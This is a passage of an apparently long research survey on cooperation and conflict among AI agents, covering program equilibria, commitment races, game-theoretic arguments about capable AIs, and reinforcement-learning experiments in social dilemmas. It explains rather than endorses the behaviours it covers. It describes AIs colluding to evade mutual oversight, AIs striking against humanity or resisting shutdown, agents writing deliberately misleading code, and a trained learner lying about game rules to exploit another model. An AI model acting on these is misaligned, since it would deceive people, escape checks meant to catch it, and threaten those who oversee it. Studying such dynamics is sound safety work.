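Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although some tried to make their code misleading. In the Coin Game, one planned to write a program that predicted its opponent's next move but looked like a simple rule for chasing coins. A player in this game gains 1 point by taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, the agents that simply maximised their score took over the population in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma,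 a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

A smaller experiment tested a looser version of the exact-copy rule. Two agents running DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. Independently written programs can therefore cooperate, but their similarity may not explain much of the result, because the instructions encouraged the agents to start by cooperating and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback.

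Agents could also publish their strategies in ordinary language. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* (2025) asks participants to describe their agent's behavior in a few paragraphs that everyone can read. People can check these descriptions more easily than code, but a description binds an agent only if the agent follows it.

### Races to commit first

Even perfectly transparent agents have to settle on one of many equilibria. In one, every program always defects. Program equilibria can produce the same wide range of outcomes as repeated games, including unequal splits. For example, one owner could impose the earlier split of 2.33 and 1.33 by submitting a program that cooperates two thirds of the time if its partner always cooperates, and defects otherwise. The partner does best to accept, because it gets at most 1 if it refuses.

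Whoever commits first therefore gets the better deal. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead AIs to commit as early as possible, before thinking it through. The problem affects agents that care only about consequences. Such an agent gives in to an unfair demand if resisting would leave it worse off, however the demand arose, so its rivals have a reason to make one. If two agents both submit the demanding program before seeing the other's, each finds that its partner does not always cooperate, and both defect. The result could be far worse in a conflict where both sides had committed to attack if refused.

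An agent might try to avoid the race by ignoring its rivals until it has made its own commitment, so that they gain nothing by committing first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay, made this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. Another proposal is a required delay before any commitment becomes binding, which gives agents time to notice clashes and withdraw. However, they may then compete to be the last to back down.

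Safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed, instead make a clash less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps at least one side and harms neither. Suppose two firms send agents to negotiate, and a deadlock would lead to a court case that costs each firm 5. The firms tell their agents to negotiate exactly as they otherwise would, but agree to settle any deadlock by arbitration, which costs each firm 2. The agents still reach any deal they would have reached before, and if they deadlock, each firm saves 3. The improvement is safe because neither firm needs to know how likely a deadlock was.

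The agents must still negotiate as if each firm would lose 5 in a deadlock. If the smaller loss made them more stubborn and the chance of deadlock rose from 10% to 30%, each firm's expected loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Each firm therefore needs a way to check the other agent's instructions. The arrangement also does not correct any unfairness in the original deal, so the agent that committed first keeps its advantage.

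## Arguments about highly capable AIs: alliance, general war or conditional peace

Some of the most disputed claims about cooperation are about AIs that nobody has built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do most kinds of human work, and a superintelligence would far outperform people. If several such AIs existed at once, each with a different non-human goal, they might form an alliance, possibly against people. Each might instead attack the others before they could attack it. Or they might stay at peace, but only under certain conditions.

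No data exist on how highly capable AIs behave, so arguments cannot show how likely alliance, general war or conditional peace is. But one consistent counterexample can refute the claim that these AIs must ally, or the claim that they must fight.

### Why capable AIs might ally

War destroys resources that both sides could have used. If two AIs agree that one of them would win a war 70% of the time, they can split the resources about 70/30 in its favor and both avoid the losses from fighting. People who expect an alliance think capable AIs would reliably find such deals and keep them, perhaps by handing everything to a joint successor. Some also expect capable AIs to converge on the same methods of reasoning, which would help each one predict the others.

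Humans might be left out of these deals even if the AIs feel no loyalty to one another, because humans negotiate slowly and cannot read an AI's code well enough to check its promises. They could be in the position of a small tribe trying to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers' envoys talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so by the time one power has considered the tribe's offer, the other has heard of it and made that power a better one.

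Colonial history only partly supports the comparison. European powers in North America fought each other repeatedly, and how an indigenous nation fared probably depended in part on which one it allied with. Similarly, AIs that share some human aims might side with people against AIs that share none.

Rivalry among AIs could also protect people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that if people can move from one superintelligence's domain to another's, the AIs have to compete for them and so take less from them. A superintelligence with no rivals would still have some reason to limit what it takes, because it would benefit from what people produce. Both arguments hold only if people produce something the AIs want, and an alliance among the AIs would end the competition for people.

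### Whether design can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can have highly capable AIs check one another's work without trusting any of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that survives some defectors | A plan that any defector can ruin |
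| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can barely see |
| Common knowledge of these conditions | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose the options in the right-hand column anyway. For example, different systems can propose competing answers while others look for errors, and none of them remembers the previous question.

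How much the systems differ matters more than how many there are. Suppose 20 systems review a deceptive plan, and each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 keep quiet is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 95%. Drexler accepts that some designs must treat several copies as a single source of information.

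Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, thinks this underestimates the AIs. He argues that if 20 AIs much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to devise a situation in which the AIs defect. Drexler replied that rejecting a promising approach would require something like a theorem, whereas his claim requires only that some workable design exists.

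Yudkowsky agreed that some possible groups of superintelligences would defect against one another, and that developers might be able to keep weaker AIs from cooperating. But he doubted that weaker AIs could do enough to protect the world before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to design and test defences in advance. Yudkowsky also objected that an AI has to reason about deception to detect it in other AIs, which makes it more dangerous. He thought it safer to build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds.

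Their disagreement is mostly about what developers can build and how soon, and general arguments about rational agents can't settle that. Drexler's conditions also imply a trade-off, because repeated meetings and visible actions help a market of negotiating agents, but a panel of AI inspectors should avoid them.

### Why every AI might strike early

The argument for general war assumes that AIs have goals with no natural stopping point. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many pencils as possible compete for the same matter, so each is a lasting threat to the other. Even two versions of the same product can be enemies. If an update will change an AI's goal from blue paperclips to red ones, the old version must act before the developer installs it.

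Waiting makes an AI stronger, but it also gives rivals time to appear. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of overpowering humanity now, and this chance doubles each year. It is alone at first, but the number of AIs grows by half each year. If humanity is overpowered, the AIs fight each other, and each has an equal chance of winning. The AI's overall chance peaks at about 7% after six or seven years, so it waits. If instead the number of AIs doubles each year and the AI's chance of overpowering humanity grows by half, its overall chance only declines, so it does best to attack at once, with a 1% chance of success. Under these assumptions, many weak AIs would attack early and fail.

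People who hold this view expect alliances among such AIs to be brief. The first AI to betray its allies would gain an advantage, and the only party strong enough to punish it would be another AI with the same motive. An AI could also win people's trust by reporting its rivals.

But incompatible goals do not by themselves make war the best choice. If the paperclip and pencil AIs destroy each other, neither gets anything, so both would prefer to split the matter or even toss a coin for all of it. The other AIs also have reason to unite against whichever one is closest to winning, which makes trying to win less attractive.

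### Why a bargain might fail

A more cautious position is that capable AIs will keep the peace only in some circumstances. The research series that includes Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) describes two ways AGIs could come to fight. They might fail to prevent a war that none of them wants, or a war that is bad for people might not be bad for them.

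Political scientists have studied the first possibility among states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the premise that fighting is costly, so some bargain should always be better for both sides. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. The first would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 on average to the first AI and 20 to the second, so both do better with any split that gives the first between 60 and 80.

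Such bargains sometimes fail because each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders expected an easy victory, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50%. Japan had better intelligence, but its leaders could not explain how they planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI that knew a secret way into its rival's computers would face the same difficulty, because the rival could fix the flaw once it heard about it.

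The AIs might let a neutral program inspect them both and predict which would win. Each would have to trust the program with all its secrets, which is especially risky if the rival can seize or copy what the program learns.

A bargain can also fail when both sides know everything relevant. Fearon attributes such failures to the commitment problem, in which at least one side would later gain by breaking the deal and nobody can force it to comply.

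### When a defector can win for good

In repeated games, the victim's ability to retaliate deters defection. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Tit-for-tat cannot protect them, however long they expect to live, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

The prisoner's dilemma needs only a small change to show when this danger ends cooperation. Suppose an agent that defects gets T = 3 in that round and has one chance, with probability q, of eliminating its partner. If it succeeds, it gets W = 3 in every later round. If it fails, both defect forever and it gets P = 1 per round. Cooperation holds if

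R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qW + (1 − q)P]/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 10 and defection is worth 3 + 4(1 + 2q), or 7 + 8q. Cooperation therefore holds only if q is at most 0.375. For any δ, the condition is

q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

The right-hand side approaches 0.5 as δ approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no amount of patience can sustain cooperation if a defector has an even chance or better of eliminating its partner. Above 0.5, more patience increases the gain from defecting. With q = 0.6, an agent gains 1.2 by defecting at δ = 0.5 and 2.8 at δ = 0.9.

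Fear of a strike can also end cooperation when q is below the limit. Take q = 0.3 and δ = 0.8. An agent that cooperates while its partner strikes gets 0 in that round. It then has a 30% chance of losing everything, and otherwise gets 1 per round. If both strike at once, the strikes cancel out and each gets 1 per round from the start. The agent's total payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner strikes |
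|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 10 | 2.8 |
| **Agent strikes** | 9.4 | 5 |

The agent should cooperate only if it is at least 79% sure that its partner will. Without the risk of elimination, 25% would be enough. Fearon doubts that two states would have trouble with this kind of problem, since they could talk. But an agent that plans to strike also wants its partner to cooperate, because it then gets 9.4 instead of 5, so a promise to cooperate is weak evidence that an agent will do so.

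A bargain over resources can fail for the same reason. Suppose the first AI would win 70% of the wars it started but only 40% of those its rival started, and each side would again lose 10 units by fighting. The first AI will attack unless it gets at least 60 of the 100 units. The second would win 60% of the wars it started, so it needs at least 50. No division gives both enough. If each side would lose 20 units by fighting, they would need only 50 and 40, and peace would be possible.

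Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the benefits of attacking first, they did not reason that one side would have to attack regardless of any agreement. A first-strike advantage more often raises the risk of war by reducing the range of bargains both sides would accept. AIs might have a larger first-strike advantage than those states did if a cyberattack could disable a rival before it responded. But an AI with hidden copies in many places would be hard to eliminate.

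Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argue in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that a long future can also make war more attractive when victory brings a lasting advantage. For example, suppose each of two AIs receives 5 per round in peacetime but spends 1 of it on defence, leaving 4. In a round of war each gets 2. Afterwards the winner gets all 10 per round and no longer needs defences, while the loser gets nothing. If each has an even chance of winning, war gives an AI 2 less now and an average of 1 more in every later round. War is therefore the better choice if δ is above 2/3. In this example patient AIs fight and impatient ones keep the peace, which reverses the usual result for repeated games.

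### When one side is about to become stronger

Fearon considers preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before it grows weaker, more common than war over the advantage of striking first. Suppose AIs A and B share resources worth 10 per round, with a discount factor of δ = 0.8, so that permanent control of all the resources is worth 50. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 5, once. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but an upgrade next round will raise that to 80%.

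Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30 to B. After the upgrade, war would be worth only 0.2 × 50 − 5 = 5 to B, so A could demand 9 of the 10 units every round and B would do no better by fighting. B foresees that peace is worth only 10 + 4 × 1 = 14, even if A gives it all 10 units in the first round, so it attacks now.

Both could have done better than war. If B received 6.5 per round forever, peace would be worth 32.5 to B and 17.5 to A, compared with 30 and 10 for war now. But A cannot credibly promise to keep giving B 6.5 per round once it is strong enough to give only 1.

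In this example, B fights because it would otherwise have to accept a bad peace, not because it expects A to attack later. Neither AI misunderstands the other's goal or strength, so the problem remains even if highly capable AIs can predict one another perfectly. This weakens the case for an alliance, unless capable AIs are also better at binding themselves to agreements.

If the upgrade raised A's chance of winning only from 30% to 35%, B could expect 5.5 per round afterwards. If A gave B all 10 units in the first round, peace would be worth 32 to B, more than the 30 it would get from war. A could therefore avert war by making concessions during a modest upgrade, but not during a very large one.

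AI development could cause large shifts in power. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which a leading company is only a month ahead of two rivals, and its most capable AI resists being shut down. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects sudden jumps in ability, partly because AIs may improve themselves, and suggests capping increases in capability. Goldstein writes about war between AIs and humanity, but two AIs would face the same bargaining problem. So could the states that build them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that rivals might attack a state before it develops superintelligence, because its later promises would not be credible.

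The stronger side may be able to solve the problem by limiting its own gains. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the motive for preventive war. An AI could similarly share an upgrade or hand over some of its computing power. This would be easier in small steps. In related work on disputed territory, Fearon found that war occurs only if even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the military odds.

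A more unusual remedy is for an AI to change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AGI might alter its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening. In the example above, A could make itself value keeping its promise to B more than the extra resources. This would work only if B could observe the change and be confident that A would not reverse it. An AI could also make its threats more credible by giving itself a desire to carry them out.

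### How non-human goals affect the bargain

Permanent victory is more valuable to an AI whose goal can absorb unlimited resources. An AI that wants to keep one bridge in good repair may gain little from owning a continent, while one that wants as many bridges as possible can use all of it. In the elimination example, the value of victory is W, the winner's payoff per round. The table shows how high the defector's chance of success can be before cooperation fails.

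| W | Limit on q at δ = 0.8 | Limit as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the same as in peace | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 11 | 7.5% | 10% |

A limited goal gives an AI less to gain from conquest but doesn't reduce its need for security, so even the bridge-repairing AI might attack if it feared that a rival would destroy its bridge.

Many AIs may care about survival only as a means to their goals. Such an AI could accept its own shutdown in exchange for a guaranteed share of resources for its goal, a deal that few governments would accept for themselves. Threatening to delete it would deter it only if deletion would set back its goal. If its developer is about to replace it with an AI that has a different goal, it may have almost nothing to lose from a desperate attack.

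Some goals also require things that are hard to divide. Suppose two AIs each need sole control of a site worth 10, each would win a war half the time, and each would lose 2 from the fighting. Each can then expect 3 from war, but 5 from a fair lottery for the site. After the draw, however, the loser can still expect 3 by fighting and gets nothing by accepting the result. For this reason, Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem and not a separate cause of war.

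An AI might also value a rival's losses for their own sake. If training accidentally produces such spite, there may be no bargain that both sides prefer to war, and better tools for making commitments would not help. Researchers who study AGI conflict therefore suggest investigating which kinds of training produce spite or a taste for risk, as well as working on bargaining.

Limits on fighting may also be harder to agree on. Goldstein points out that human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities, while AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory. Two AIs might agree on limits more easily with each other than with people. For example, they could agree to spare each other's backups.

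### Law and property among AIs

People also have conflicting goals and unequal power, yet they settle most disputes without violence. One proposal is to bring AIs into the same legal system by letting them own property, make contracts and earn wages. An AI that wanted paperclips could then do paid work and spend its earnings on paperclips, even if its employer did not share its goal. The AI would also avoid the risk of attempting a takeover, which might fail or be discovered as it recruited allies.

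Supporters add that AIs also become obsolete. If the most capable AIs of one generation seize the property of weaker agents, they set a precedent that the next generation can use against them. The most capable AIs might therefore respect everyone's property, including people's, to protect their own later.

Critics reply that one AI's theft barely affects the precedent, so each has an incentive to steal and hope that the others won't. Supporters answer that courts can punish individual theft, and that the precedent only has to prevent a large group from seizing property together. But the precedent gives no protection against AIs that expect never to be overtaken. If the generation before them can foresee this, it has no reason to expect the precedent to protect it. The same reasoning can then undermine the precedent for each earlier generation, as it undermines cooperation in a repeated game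 with a known last round.

Human law also has limits as a model. People do not give animals property rights, and some critics expect AIs to treat people the same way once people have little to offer. Supporters respond that animals cannot make contracts or take part in legal institutions, whereas retired people keep their property even when they can no longer work or defend themselves. But retired people live among relatives and fellow citizens who care about them and expect to grow old themselves.

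A legal system must also be able to enforce its decisions. In the elimination example with W = 3 and δ = 0.8, suppose the authorities shut down any attacker that fails, so that it gets 0 per round afterwards instead of 1. Cooperation then holds up to q = 0.58 rather than 0.375. To deter an attacker that is very likely to succeed, the authorities would also have to take back what it won. They would need to be stronger than the winner, which again raises the question of what would restrain the authorities.

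Goldstein suggests giving AIs citizenship in existing democracies or a democratic state of their own, so that they could pursue their goals peacefully. This might work while humans and AIs have comparable power. Goldstein excludes AIs much stronger than humans from the analysis because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens.

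## Training experiments: agents that learn to cooperate

Developers seldom write an agent's strategy by hand. More often they use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more than expected. When two agents learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma this way at the same time, they usually end up defecting, even if δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

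### Why separate learners defect

Each agent learns as if its partner's strategy were fixed, so whether it learns to cooperate depends on how the partner currently responds. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a condition for very long games between agents that react only to each other's last move. Let r be the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates, minus its probability of cooperating after the agent defects. This makes r 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a permanent defector. If the agent cooperates in 10 more rounds out of every 100, its partner cooperates in 10r more. With the running example's payoffs, the agent loses 10 from its own extra cooperation and gains 20r from its partner's, so its total payoff rises only if r is above 1/2.

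An untrained agent's moves depend little on its partner's last move, so its r is near 0 and the partner learns to defect. In response, the agent learns to defect too. Retaliating might eventually teach the partner to cooperate, but an agent that treats its partner's strategy as fixed doesn't take this into account.

Memory alone does not solve the problem. A learner that remembers the last round could play tit-for-tat, but it can still settle on defection.

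Agents that learn separately sometimes cooperate, as the simple programs in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments did. Wolfe and Plotkin found one way this can happen in a simulation of 2,500 selfish learners, each of which played all the others in pairs. The learners became permanent defectors when they all learned at the same speed. But when some learned up to 39 times as fast as others and the average speed was unchanged, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that forgives about half of all defections.

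In both simulations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. The next stage depended on how many still returned cooperation, which the slow learners had not yet stopped doing. The agents in this model have exact information about which small change to their strategy would raise their payoff fastest, whereas real learners have to estimate it from noisy experience.

### Learning how a partner learns

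In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method in which an agent calculates how its strategy would change its partner's next learning step, then chooses the strategy that gives it the highest reward after that step. Ordinary learners defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but pairs using this method mostly learned tit-for-tat. Researchers call the approach opponent-shaping, and an agent that uses it a learning-aware agent. Some later methods, described in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), drop the explicit calculation and instead let an agent observe how its actions affect its partner's learning.

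*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why agents that try to influence each other for their own benefit can end up cooperating. The explanation rests on extortion, in which an agent rewards its partner just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms. The paper's learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners, even when they started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

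The extortioner described earlier, which returns 80% of its partner's cooperation and never forgives a defection, shows how this can happen. Two such agents earn only 1 each, but r is 0.8 for both, so each would gain by cooperating more. If one starts to forgive 10% of defections, its average payoff rises to about 1.14 and its partner's to about 1.27. The partner can also gain by becoming more generous.

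Meulemans and colleagues found that groups containing both ordinary and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. In the mixed groups, the learning-aware agents had a reason to stop defecting and start extorting the ordinary learners. Meeting other extortioners then pushed them towards cooperation.

The same work included a more complicated game in which two agents gather apples that grow faster when somebody cleans a nearby river. Each agent can also freeze the other temporarily. Meulemans and colleagues found that when their learning-aware agents were paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents still got them to do most of the cleaning.

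### Cooperation from varied partners

In these experiments, designers divided the agents into ordinary and learning-aware ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one kind of agent can fill both roles if it trains with varied partners.

Their agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with 1 subtracted from each of the running payoffs. Half of an agent's games were against another learner, and half were against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves.

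Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first was a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which each agent adjusts its strategy to raise its own reward. In the second, a network learned to predict how games would unfold, and the agent used it to simulate the next 15 rounds before each move. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead of cooperation. In one, Weis and colleagues told agents at the start of a game either that they faced another learner or the exact probabilities of the fixed strategy they faced. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so agents trained only against another learner. For the prediction-based method, this second test also had the network study random moves beforehand instead of the games it had studied before, so removing the fixed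 strategies may not explain the whole difference.

Weis and colleagues then tested the steps that they thought led to cooperation:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a new partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. The network itself did not change during the game; the agent adapted by using the record of earlier rounds.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that always looks for the best reply will accept unfair cooperation if the alternative is worse.
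3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and further training reinforced the change.

In the full experiment, the fixed strategies keep every agent adaptable, which leaves it open to extortion by the other learners. The agents' attempts to extort one another lead them to cooperate.

The last step was unreliable with the standard learning method. Extortioners trained this way moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection. Every experiment also involved only two agents, one game and small networks. Each game lasted exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat as close enough to an endless game for networks of this size. A more capable agent might learn to exploit the known ending.

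The labels told an agent its partner's whole strategy or type in advance, which removed the need to adapt. Agent identifiers tied to a public record of past conduct give an agent evidence to adapt to, so the result about labels need not count against them. Identifiers without much history may still do harm. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) found that identifying opponents hindered cooperation among many learners on a network. A cooperative agent had to learn how to handle each partner without being exploited, while a defector could gain by learning to exploit just one. Agents that saw the last five or ten moves relied less on the identifiers.

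### Shaped learning for language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models slid into defection despite starting with habits from human text and from training to be helpful, which might have helped them resist. The researchers trained openly available models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, to maximise their own reward against copies of themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to hide the game's identity, every model at first earned more than it would have from mutual defection, then drifted towards mutual defection. The models also became greedy in two games about dividing items.

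One of these games, Trust-and-Split, lets the agents talk. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let the winner take all the coins. After ordinary training, agents reported their hands honestly but then asked for all ten coins.

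Foerster's original method would be far too slow for language models, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of adjustable values in the network. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which requires less computation. Ordinary training strengthens an action if it turned out better than expected for the agent. Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into the learning rule by also considering whether the action was good for the partner. If the agent has done well recently, training strengthens actions that help its partner, and if it has done badly, training discourages them.

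The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for a small Qwen model trained in three ways.

| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' combined payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the combined payoff did best with each other but were easy to exploit. Those trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less with each other but lost little to greedy partners. In one game, an agent answered a greedy demand with one of its own and cooperated again once its partner did. Instructing an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two games about dividing items.

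Piche and colleagues also trained new learners to earn as much as possible from a fixed partner. Against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, a learner began to profit after about 50 training steps, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learners could not gain by exploiting it and learned to cooperate.

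The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a rival would be unlikely to share. A developer can avoid needing a rival's rewards by training the agent against copies of itself, since the agent no longer needs its partner's rewards once it is trained.

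Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary training with varied partners could also work for language models, which already adapt to what they read. When Piche and colleagues removed the reciprocal part of the learning rule but still trained each agent against earlier versions of itself, every run ended in greedy play. This is only a partial test of the suggestion, because earlier versions of one agent are probably much less varied than randomly drawn strategies.

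### Rewards for moral conduct

Developers can also change what an agent is trying to achieve. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2, a small language model with about 2 billion adjustable values, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that paid 3 each for mutual cooperation and 4 to a lone defector. They compared several rewards:

- a selfish reward, equal to the model's own payoff;
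- a utilitarian reward, equal to both players' combined payoff;
- a rule-based reward, which took away 3 points if the model defected on a partner that had just cooperated.

The selfish model learned to defect even against a tit-for-tat player. In a long game, this earns about 1 per round, while cooperating earns 3, so the training evidently taught it to pursue the immediate payoff. The rule-based model almost never defected on a cooperator. Switching from the selfish reward to either moral reward halfway through training partly undid the selfish habit, and in later tests the switched models played much like those given moral rewards from the start.

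Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the actions. The rule-based model kept to its rule and mostly defected after its partner defected. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of its partner's actions or the game's payoffs. It cooperated even in a game where defecting would have raised the players' combined payoff, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to raise that payoff.

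It is uncertain how far such training generalizes. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that they had partly learned habits tied to those words. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the training game to show that the models had learned anything general.

A later study, *Pedagogical Games*, trained a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games, then counted its harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games. Training on two-player reciprocity games, which most of this research uses, did not carry over to those settings. The games also had to suit the model's ability.

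### Larger groups

Retaliation is harder to target in a group, because an agent that withholds from a common pool hurts everyone who shares it. Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 learners avoided this problem because they met in pairs. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes studies in which separate learners contributed more to public goods when the researchers changed the game itself by adding reputation systems or adaptive rewards.

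*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors by default. Over a simulated century, companies decide how much capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors decide which companies to fund. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners and spent their climate money more effectively.

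However, the simulation was hardly a dilemma until Duque and colleagues made climate spending 70 times as effective. Before that change, ordinary learners already did about as well as the group could, and even very strong rewards for climate-friendly investment barely changed the outcome. Their result shows that opponent-shaping can work with more than two agents, but it is weak evidence about real climate policy.

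### Whether an owner would choose a cooperative agent

Training methods can produce cooperative agents, but owners may stop using them if rivals exploit them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints made language models more cooperative but easier for selfish agents to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, an owner surrounded by greedy agents would lose more than a third of its payoff by switching to an agent trained on the combined payoff.

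Conditional cooperators are much less exposed. The first owner to switch from a greedy agent to one trained with Advantage Alignment would lose only about 5%, earning 26.2 instead of 27.5. If a share a of randomly met partners also use such agents, the switch pays when

41.6a + 26.2(1 − a) > 30.0a + 27.5(1 − a),

which is true once a is above about 10%. Results varied widely between training runs, so this figure is rough. But the gap is large enough that a modest group of owners could probably make the switch worthwhile for others.

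The agents trained on the combined payoff could not easily displace those trained with Advantage Alignment either. They earned 37.1 when paired with Advantage Alignment agents, which earned 44.9 in those pairings and 41.6 when paired with each other. This removes one cause of the decay seen with tit-for-tat, where unconditional cooperators spread by chance.

The same numbers show that an agent can resist exploitation and still take advantage of a trusting partner, and owners may prefer such agents. In simulations in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), selfish learners came to cooperate as much with strongly extortionate partners as with strongly generous ones, so an owner would earn more from extortion against such learners. The pressure towards fair cooperation that Weis and colleagues found arises only when both sides can extort.

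Owners also keep retraining their agents. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, models trained purely for their own payoff became greedy when they trained against copies that were also learning, but learned to cooperate when they trained against a fixed partner that reciprocated. A market could therefore lose its cooperation if many owners retrained their agents against one another at once, whereas retraining each agent against partners that still retaliated might preserve it.

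## Language models in social dilemmas without added rules

Most companies take a general language model from a developer and write instructions for it, rather than training an agent for the dilemmas it will meet. How the agent treats other agents therefore depends largely on tendencies the model already has. Researchers study those tendencies by describing a game in words and asking the model to choose a move.

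In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, recent models mostly defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models, and eight defected essentially every time, as Tewolde and colleagues also found in their baseline games. The ninth, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated in some trials and defected in others. Models differ much more in repeated games.

### From 1.5% to 71.5%

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each model received the rules, the full history and the number of rounds, usually ten, with the options labeled by neutral letters such as J and F.

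| Model | Developer | Opponents | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | OpenAI | Models and fixed strategies | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | OpenAI | Models and fixed strategies | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | Models and fixed strategies | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | Models and fixed strategies | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Fixed strategies only | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | Models and fixed strategies | 8.3% |
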